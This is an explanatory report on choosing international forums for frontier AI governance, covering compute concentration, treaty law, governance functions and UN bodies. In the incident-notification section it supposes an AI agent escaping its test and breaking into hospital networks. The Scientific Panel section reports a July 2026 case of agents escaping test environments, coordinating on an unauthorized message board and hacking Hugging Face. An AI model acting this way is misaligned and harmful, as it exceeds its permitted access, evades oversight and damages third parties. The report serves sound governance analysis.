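# Choosing international forums for frontier AI governance, and what a leading developer outside the treaty changes

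## Frontier AI, its leading developers and how treaties bind

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, meaning both the models and the systems that developers build on them. A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, produce it. Its risks extend beyond those two countries, since people all over the world can use many of these models and anyone can download some of them. States have therefore begun to look for common rules, in forums that range from treaty organizations to talks between two governments. However, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the United States, which has the most frontier AI, opposes United Nations governance of the technology.

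### What counts as frontier AI

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, while specialised AI serves one function. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines it as models at or near the state of the art. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which companies made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul, similarly cover general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

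*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that frontier AI still has no single agreed definition. Some definitions rank models by capability alone, while others cover only models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A treaty's drafters would have to choose between these approaches. Rules based on rank would cover the leading model even if it were harmless, while rules based on danger would require someone to show the danger first, and the developer usually holds the evidence.

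Ranking also needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under both rules, a model stops counting as it ages, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Both also miss specialised models, such as one trained on biological data, that may be dangerous yet score badly on general tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain. It sets no fixed threshold and acknowledges that the boundary will move.

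Legislators tend to use numerical thresholds to define which AI models and developers a law covers. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, and singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Training computation is fairly easy to count, but it is becoming a worse guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use. A developer can now stay under a training threshold and still match models that crossed it. California can amend a statute in one legislative session, whereas the parties to a treaty may need years to change a threshold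 in its text.

### Who develops it

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes most states and nearly all companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025, from a list that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The United States produced 50 of them, China 30 and South Korea 5; France, Canada, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies alone accounted for 87. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. Epoch AI also lists models for historical significance or citations, so "notable" is a looser test than "frontier", and the count probably overstates how crowded the field is.

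Computing power is a better indicator of who could build the next frontier model. The usual baseline is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which describes AI supercomputers as of March 2025. The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which used customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power had gone since 2022.

| What the source measured | Period | United States | China |
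|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers, by location (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI computing power, by the country where it ended up (Epoch AI) | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Notable models, by developers' country (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 50 of 95 | 30 of 95 |

In the October 2026 estimate, all other countries together hold about 18%. The first two rows measure different things, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. Pilz and colleagues also had limited data. They put China's share at about 40% at the start of 2022 but could not tell whether that peak was real.

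The figures for China are the weakest. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats them as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little about its computing. Smuggling adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit, were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. Epoch AI made the estimate twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from evidence of their resale inside China. The two ranges substantially overlap, but the high end of the overall estimate is still more than five times the low end.

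Computing power is also not always controlled by the country where it is located. A Chinese company can rent machines in another country, and an American company can own a data centre in the Gulf. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the top frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI, so a country's share is a better guide to what it could do than to what it is doing. The concentration looks even greater for training alone. Dror Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch AI's model database, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

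These shares could change while diplomats negotiate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so the machines of 2024 will soon be a small part of the total. But chip supply gives little reason to expect China to overtake the United States, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. For the next few years, a treaty would need the United States to cover most of the world's capacity, and China to cover the only other large national programme.

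### Why a treaty reaches companies only through states

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making and leaving treaties. It entered into force in 1980, and the United Nations lists 119 parties. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. However, the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary international law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they joined the treaty.

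A treaty, as the convention defines it, is a written agreement between states. Some treaties, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity, also admit organizations of states, such as the European Union. Companies such as OpenAI cannot join. If the United States or China ratified a treaty, its companies would ordinarily have new duties only once national law imposed them.

Suppose states agree by treaty to make developers report serious incidents. Each state must then pass a statute, or have a regulator use its existing powers, to bind the companies under its jurisdiction. The regulator can then fine a company that fails to report. If a state does neither, the other parties can bring a complaint against the state but not the company, and the state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without a further statute, but if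 the treaty contains only a general duty to "ensure" reporting, someone must still name the regulator and set the deadline and the fine.

Domestic law can bind AI companies without a treaty. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to have written safety frameworks and report incidents. The Seoul commitments also apply directly to companies, but they are voluntary, and no state can enforce them as treaty law.

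### From signature to withdrawal

After negotiators adopt a text, the treaty opens for **signature**. Most large treaties require a further step before a state is bound. For those treaties, signature authenticates the text and expresses the state's willingness to continue the process, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

The next step is **ratification**, the act by which a state establishes internationally that it consents to be bound. The word is also used loosely for the domestic vote on a treaty. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, and the country has consented only when its government deposits the formal instrument with the treaty's depositary. Acceptance and approval have the same effect as ratification. A state that missed the signing period can accede, which has the combined effect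 of signature and ratification. However, for treaties of the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organization with 46 members, accession may require an invitation from its Committee of Ministers.

Consent has no effect until the treaty's **entry into force**. The text normally sets the condition for this, often a number of ratifications. If it sets none, every negotiating state must consent. Drafters can also require ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A state becomes a party only when it has consented to a treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Every other state is a non-party.

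When a state signs, ratifies or accedes to a treaty, it may attach a **reservation**, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. For example, it might accept incident reporting except for models that its armed forces use. A state listed as a party may therefore have promised less than the full treaty requires. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that the treaty prohibits and those incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties may object to a reservation, and they can invoke the same exception against the reserving state.

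**Withdrawal** follows the treaty's own terms or requires the consent of all parties. If the text is silent, a state generally may not leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must then give twelve months' notice. Leaving ends future duties but does not cancel what the state already owed. Twelve months is a long time in this field because, at the current rate of growth, the computing power of the chips sold in a quarter would rise to about two and a half times its starting level in that period.

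### Articles 18 and 34

Article 18 covers the interval before a treaty binds. A state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless that wait is unduly long.

The duty is much weaker than compliance. If a treaty capped the size of training runs and a signatory's company exceeded the cap a month after signing, the signatory could argue that this did not defeat the treaty's purpose, because it could still observe the cap once the treaty bound it. It would have a harder case if it published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system that the treaty would oblige parties to keep secure, because ratifying later could not undo the release. Many cases between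 these two would be open to dispute, and Article 18 provides no inspector or penalty. A signatory can also end the duty by letter, as the United States did in 2002 when it told the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court.

Under Article 34 of the convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party, or "third state", without its consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties intend it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Silence does not count as acceptance, however many other states have joined. A treaty rule can also bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, which requires widespread practice that states accept as legally required. However, a state that objects from the start and keeps objecting can usually exempt itself, and a leading state could do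 this for rules on a technology as new as frontier AI.

Article 34 leaves the parties free to change how they treat a non-party. They may close their markets to its models or refuse to sell it chips, as long as this does not breach other obligations they owe it, such as those under trade agreements.

### Three ways of being outside

A state that never signs has no duty under the treaty, not even the weak one in Article 18. It can train whatever models its own law allows, and it may accede later if the treaty permits.

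A state that signs a treaty but does not ratify it is still a third state, so the treaty's substantive rules do not bind it. Article 18 nevertheless restrains it until it renounces its signature. The United States entered this position in 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. Headlines about signatories hide this difference, and a treaty with many signatories may bind few of them to its rules. Ratification may also stall in a legislature, where foreign governments have less influence than in negotiations.

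Unlike a state, a company cannot join the treaty, and if its home state is outside, that state has no treaty duty to regulate it. Other states may still be able to regulate it, because a large AI company usually has customers, subsidiaries or data centres abroad, and each party can apply its own law to what happens on its territory. Conversely, a company from a party state may build its next data centre in a non-party state, where the treaty places no duty on the local government.

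### The order of decisions

A government that wants to govern frontier AI with others does best to start with the separate jobs, such as assessing risks, setting standards, reporting incidents and verifying limits, because a forum that suits one may be useless for another. It can then examine the possible forums: the United Nations bodies, the existing AI treaties, small groups such as the US-China dialogue and the G7, the trade and standard-setting bodies, and a new agency with inspection powers. Next, it has to work out how much less effectively each job could be done without a leading state. The answer determines which treaty terms are worth their drawbacks, whether to draw the absent state in or contain the effects of its absence, and how far national law must reach that state's companies. Only then can the government assign each job to a forum.

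## The governance functions and what each asks of a forum

Frontier AI governance has eight main functions, which do not all depend on the same states. Two rival governments might exchange reports of AI accidents but refuse to let each other's inspectors into a data centre, so a forum that can't start until they agree to both will probably get neither.

### Eight functions

Scientific assessment means collecting evidence on what frontier AI can do and what harm it may cause, and judging how strong that evidence is. The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known example. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and 29 governments back it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Technical standards are agreed ways of doing something, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If Britain and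 South Korea use the same test, a regulator in Seoul can rely on a result from London.

Incident notification means telling other governments when something has gone wrong. Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, and the agent escapes the test and breaks into hospital networks in three countries. Those countries need to know within hours what they are dealing with. Model evaluation ideally happens before release. Testers might measure whether a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help.

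Limits on development or deployment restrict what developers may build or release. A treaty could cap the computation used in a training run, or forbid developers to publish the weights of models with dangerous biological capabilities. Verifying that a state has kept its promise to observe a cap means using inspectors or monitoring equipment to check that no data centre has carried out a larger run. This differs from evaluation, which examines the model itself, because a model could pass every safety test even though its developer broke the cap to train it.

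Control of inputs restricts access to the chips and chip-making machines that developers need. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already do this through export controls on China. Sharing benefits and capacity gives other countries access to frontier AI and the means to use it, for example by paying for Kenyan universities to use a leading model and training engineers to adapt it to local languages.

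### Where the approach comes from

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also starts from eight functions but divides them differently. Four concern research and access: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four are setting standards, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs. Incident notification is not a separate function in this list, and monitoring compliance includes audits, evaluations and licences. Evaluation is better separated from verification, because a company can let a foreign institute test its model without its government signing anything, whereas inspectors who verify a treaty need the state's consent.

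Ho and colleagues then grouped their functions into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to models. In their table, only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs clearly help manage geopolitical risks, such as states' reluctance to regulate developers who give them an advantage over rivals. In 2023 they could name existing international efforts for only three of the eight functions: building consensus, setting standards and controlling inputs. In 2026 the World Internet Conference still rates evaluation and verification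 among the weaker areas of frontier AI governance.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilization and emergency response
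- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

They found many proposals for an enforcement body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but few for emergency response, despite precedents such as the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The review also collects objections to each model. Critics of an IPCC for AI point out that almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments preceded the IPCC, and that researchers often lack access to data on digital technologies. Bodies that seek political consensus among many states may reach only the weakest agreement that every state can accept. One study in the review found that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on setting standards, but that their governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical standards.

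Maas and Villalobos did not systematically assess how well the models work, so their classification lists options without ranking them. They also focused on new institutions, while acknowledging that states now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many scholars reject copying any single institution and expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. If those scholars are right, a government has to choose a forum for each function separately.

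### Three kinds of cooperation problem

Several of these functions produce public goods, which are available to everyone and which one user does not use up at another's expense. A published assessment of AI risks is one. Since a state can enjoy such a good without paying for it, each has a reason to leave the work to others. How much harm this does depends on how the separate contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. If three states contribute x₁, x₂ and x₃, the amount of the good, X, is:

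- additive: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- weakest-link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃
- best-shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

Suppose three states contribute 6, 3 and 1. The additive rule gives 10, the weakest-link rule 1 and the best-shot rule 6. If the third state raises its contribution to 2, the additive result rises by a tenth to 11, the weakest-link result doubles to 2 and the best-shot result stays at 6.

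The economist Scott Barrett applied this kind of reasoning to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Efforts to mitigate climate change add up, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Polio eradication depends on the weakest link, since the virus can spread again from one country that fails to eliminate it. One capable country is enough to deflect an asteroid.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions tend to fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the additive rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. In a weakest-link problem, any one state can spoil the result, but a state that shirks also loses the benefit itself because others cannot make up for it. In a best-shot problem, each capable state can wait for another to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public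 Goods* tested this in experiments where participants contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported the theory.

This is less encouraging for AI than it sounds, because the theory assumes that every contributor wants the good. A state may prefer that its rivals observe a limit that it secretly exceeds. Barrett's book of the same name puts such cases in a separate category, mutual restraint, and has another for coordination on common standards. The research group AI Impacts (2016) classes nuclear non-proliferation as mutual restraint, because many countries have strong incentives to keep a nuclear deterrent. A limit on frontier AI would have the same difficulty. Hirshleifer's rules can therefore show which states a function needs, but not whether those states will comply.

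### Which states each function needs

| Function | Kind of problem | States it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Best-shot | A few states with the expertise, if companies supply data |
| Technical standards | Additive | States with large markets; every further adopter helps |
| Incident notification | Additive | States that host leading companies; every further reporter helps |
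| Evaluation of models | Best-shot | One state with a capable institute and access to the model |
| Limits on development or deployment | Weakest-link | Every state that could host the restricted activity |
| Verification of limits | Weakest-link | The same states, each of which must accept checks |
| Control of chips and other inputs | Weakest-link | Every state that makes the scarce inputs or could resell them in bulk |
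| Sharing of benefits and capacity | Additive | States with models, chips or money to share |

A country without enough chips cannot break a cap on very large training runs, whatever its laws. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so a cap could begin with them and the countries to which their companies might move. The group would probably grow as training became cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million today would cost $5 million in four years, and many more states could host it. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights, however, needs wide membership from the start, because a release in any one country makes the model available worldwide.

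Verification requires the participation of the same states as the limit, and it also requires tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals rely on technical mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that are not yet good enough for governments to use.

Chip controls can survive some failure, because even with smuggled chips China has far less computing power than the United States. Economists call this a weaker-link problem, in which the smallest contribution matters most but does not alone decide the result. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design institutions for such problems that make them better off and that none has a reason to leave. However, its model starts from identical countries, and the states that matter for AI are very unequal.

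Some of the other placements in the table are debatable. One institute can evaluate a model for the whole world only if the developer gives it access, so a best-shot function may still depend on a leading company. One excellent scientific report is enough to inform governments, but they may ignore it if they had no part in it. Ho and colleagues warn, however, that broad representation may make it harder for scientists to reach a meaningful consensus. Incident notification is classed as additive because each report is useful even if other states send none, but reports about other incidents do not make up for a state concealing one that is spreading fast.

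Additive functions also carry a political risk, because many small contributors can distract from the absence of a large one. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading states and developers.

### Fitting the institution to the problem

These states must also agree on the terms for working together. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states design institutions to solve particular problems, so the differences between institutions are not random. It examines five features: who belongs, which issues the institution covers, how much a central body does, who controls decisions, and how easily the rules can change. The best design depends on how tempting it is to cheat, how much states disagree over who should gain, how many states are involved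 and how unequal they are, and what they are uncertain about.

From this they derive sixteen conjectures, several of which bear on AI:

- When cheating is tempting, membership should be smaller, so that members can keep the benefits from outsiders.
- When some states contribute much more than others, they will demand more control, and the others will grant it to keep them inside. The veto in the UN Security Council and the weighted votes in the International Monetary Fund are examples.
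- When states cannot observe each other's behaviour, a central body should collect the information.
- When nobody knows how the subject will develop, the rules should be easy to change. This becomes harder as membership grows, which is why the forty or so countries in a commodity agreement renegotiate it much less often than the G7 countries renegotiate monetary agreements.

These recommendations can conflict. A cap on training runs would tempt states to cheat, which favours a small membership. It would also cause disputes over who gains, which are easier to settle among many states. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a different feature of the agreement to solve each problem. States could keep the membership small and cover more issues, so that a state that loses on one issue gains on another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states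 that gave up nuclear weapons. A limit on frontier AI could similarly come with access to models or computing power.

Realists, who explain international politics through the power of states, object that institutions merely reflect that power. In their view, strong states pick the forum that serves them, and its fit with the problem is secondary. One of Koremenos and colleagues' own examples gives this objection some support. The World Intellectual Property Organization seemed the obvious place for rules on intellectual property, but the countries that produced the most patents moved the issue to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where enforcement was stronger. The WTO suited the problem as those countries saw it, but countries that mostly imported technology might have described the problem differently. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*,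 Roger (2016) also calls fit with modern problems a "weak and incomplete" explanation for why states choose informal bodies.

Koremenos and colleagues reply that states would not fight so hard over the design of institutions if it had no effect, and that institutions often outlast the balance of power that produced them. Germany and Japan, for example, still have no permanent seats on the Security Council because of a decision from 1944–45. This is a good answer to the claim that institutions don't matter, but it does not show that their design suits the problem better than it suits the strongest states. For a government choosing a forum, the realists' point is mainly practical, because even a well-suited forum is of little use if a state whose participation is necessary will not take part. Better voting rules, for example, would not necessarily end US opposition to UN governance of AI.

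### Five questions to ask of every forum

These arguments lead to five questions:

1. Which leading states are inside?
2. What can the forum decide, and by what vote?
3. How fast can it act?
4. Can it protect secrets?
5. What follows a breach?

A list of members only partly answers the question about leading states. Before joining the WTO, a country must bring important domestic rules into line with the organization's, so joining is evidence of commitment. Membership in a forum that imposes no obligations is little evidence of what a leading state intends to do.

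If every member of a forum has a veto, one leading state can block any decision, but if a majority can outvote the leading states, they may leave or never join. The voting rule matters less in a forum that can only make recommendations, since no member has to follow them.

Speed includes both responding to an emergency and changing the rules. Maas and Villalobos point out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document only in 1961 and received stronger inspection powers in 1997. Frontier AI changes much faster. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available.

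Secrecy is central to frontier AI, though it is not among the five features that Koremenos and colleagues study. States may fear that inspectors will pass their secrets to an adversary, and companies have similar fears about competitors. Maas and Villalobos review a proposal from Trager and colleagues to reduce this risk through jurisdictional certification, in which national regulators supervise the companies and an international body certifies each country's regulation.

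Most international organizations leave it to their members to punish breaches. When a WTO panel finds a violation, for example, the injured country carries out any retaliation. In aviation, states may close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention comes closer to what frontier AI would need, because national courts punish companies while a central inspection system checks that governments police their own firms.

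### Incident notification, question by question

If an American company were testing the agent that broke into hospital networks in three countries, only the company and perhaps the US government would know at first which model was involved, what instructions it had and how to shut it down. A forum without the United States would therefore have to rely on what the hospitals could work out. The same would apply to a forum without China if the developer were Chinese. Other members would still be useful, since one of the hospitals might notice the attack before the company did.

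Incident reporting would require the forum to decide very little. Its members would have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, who must report it and by when, and consensus is acceptable for those decisions. After that, the forum's staff should be able to pass on a warning without a vote, because a government whose company had caused the incident would have a strong reason to delay the vote.

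Warnings would also need to go out within hours, so every member would need a contact point staffed day and night. An annual meeting could be enough to revise the definitions, as long as staff could issue provisional guidance when a new kind of incident appeared.

Secrecy is harder, because a useful warning may describe an unrepaired software flaw that any reader could exploit. The forum could send the technical details only to the contact points and publish a summary after the repair. Members would not need to disclose a model's weights or training methods. They would probably insist on an exception for military systems, which would leave a gap in the reporting, but the leading states might not take part without the exception.

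Other members could often discover a failure to report, because the victims have their own evidence, but punishing it would be difficult. They could publish their findings, or stop sending warnings to a state that repeatedly concealed incidents. But withholding warnings could backfire, because the state would be slower to stop an attack spreading through its networks to other countries.

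## The United Nations bodies

The United Nations includes every state that hosts a frontier AI company and nearly every state that frontier models could harm, but it has little power over them. The General Assembly can only recommend rules to its 193 members. The Security Council can impose binding rules, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. In 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a dialogue between governments, but neither can make rules. While the United States opposes UN governance of AI, the UN can still assess the science, help poorer countries take part and work on shared definitions, but it can't restrain the companies that build frontier AI.

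| Question | General Assembly | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the leading states inside? | Yes | Experts from both, in a personal capacity | Open to both | Yes, each with a veto |
| What can it decide? | Recommendations, by majority or two thirds | Its own findings | Nothing binding | Binding measures, by nine votes of 15 and no veto |
| How fast can it act? | Months or years | Yearly reports, with briefs in between | Sessions many months apart | Days, if the permanent members agree |
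| Can it protect secrets? | No, it debates in public | It has no right to confidential data | No | Partly; it can meet in private, but 15 states attend |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Nothing | Nothing | Sanctions, which a veto can also stop |

### The General Assembly

The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. Most resolutions need a majority of the states that vote yes or no, while "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. The Assembly can bind its members on internal matters such as the UN budget, but its resolutions on how states should behave are only recommendations, even when worded as orders.

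In late 2025, for instance, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for the resolution and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, and the resolution does not bind them. A broader resolution on military AI, which set up informal discussions in Geneva, passed by 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia again voting against.

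The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty. It adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after India had blocked agreement at the negotiating conference. A majority could adopt a frontier AI treaty over American objections in the same way. However, adoption does not bind any state, and the test-ban treaty has still not entered into force because it lacks the required ratifications.

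The United States has not always opposed the Assembly's work on AI. It proposed the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, adopted in March 2024. Its national security adviser called the adoption a "historic step forward", according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In it, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Later that year, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, with American support, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In August 2025, with Donald Trump in office, the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus. The European Union's speaker that day welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly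 Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it accused of close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

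### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve until February 2029. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. They sit in a personal capacity, so their findings do not commit their governments. Each year they must synthesize existing research in a report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They cannot order a company to hand over data and have no mandate to test models themselves.

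The Republic identifies the Panel's two American members as Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor of linguistics. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing. Neither American comes from a frontier laboratory, so the Panel depends on companies' voluntary disclosures for evidence on unreleased models.

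The Panel published its first report in July 2026 and a brief on AI agents in September. The brief covered a July incident in which agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, the Panel concluded that the incident gives no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control.

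Two months is quick for a UN body, and the Panel did not soften its conclusion to spare a leading company. But the attack was over, and its victim had already made it public, before the brief explained it. The brief is therefore evidence that the Panel can assess past incidents, but it doesn't show whether the Panel could warn anyone of a future one.

The Panel's independence is harder to judge. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China asked them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, as a "core issue". That is a legitimate subject for a body that answers to 193 states, but it leaves the Panel less time for the dangers of the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* already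 covers those dangers, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss AI policy, and companies, researchers and civil society can take part. The Assembly launched it in New York in September 2025. Its first full session took place over two days in Geneva in July 2026.

The session produced no binding agreement. Its main product is an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who released it on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs found broad agreement in several areas, most notably on protecting children from AI-related harm. Few governments would oppose protecting children, so agreement on it is weak evidence that the same governments could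 agree on tests for dangerous capabilities.

Joris de Mooij, who wrote that analysis, argues that including every country on formally equal terms gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priorities. Any they reach will be political statements with no legal force.

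Participating on equal terms also takes money, because a country gains little from its right to speak in New York if it cannot send an expert there. Zambia complained in November 2026 that nobody had secured the funds for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second session.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose a rule on a state that refuses to join an AI treaty. All UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions, so it does not need their consent again. It must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order economic sanctions and other measures.

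The Security Council has also used this power to make law for all states. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to regulate its frontier AI developers. Several governments objected to Resolution 1540 because the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world, and they would surely object again.

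A resolution of this kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. Abstaining does not block it. Since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which may embarrass the state that cast it but does not reverse the result. The Council therefore cannot limit American or Chinese AI development, or punish either government for breaking a promise, if that government objects. If the two governments accepted a cap on training runs and won over the other three permanent members, the Council could extend the cap to every country where a company might otherwise build its next data centre, without waiting for those countries to ratify it.

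The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, so a permanent member that opposes UN governance of AI can't stop the Council from discussing AI. The Council has done so repeatedly. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired another meeting on AI in 2024.

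On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France convened it and invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports requests from three of them. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for governments and experts to share new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments.

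The meeting ended without an agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to outlaw biological weapons in private hands, whatever tools people use to make them, so Amodei's ban would probably be the easiest of these requests for the Council to meet, but it would add little to existing law.

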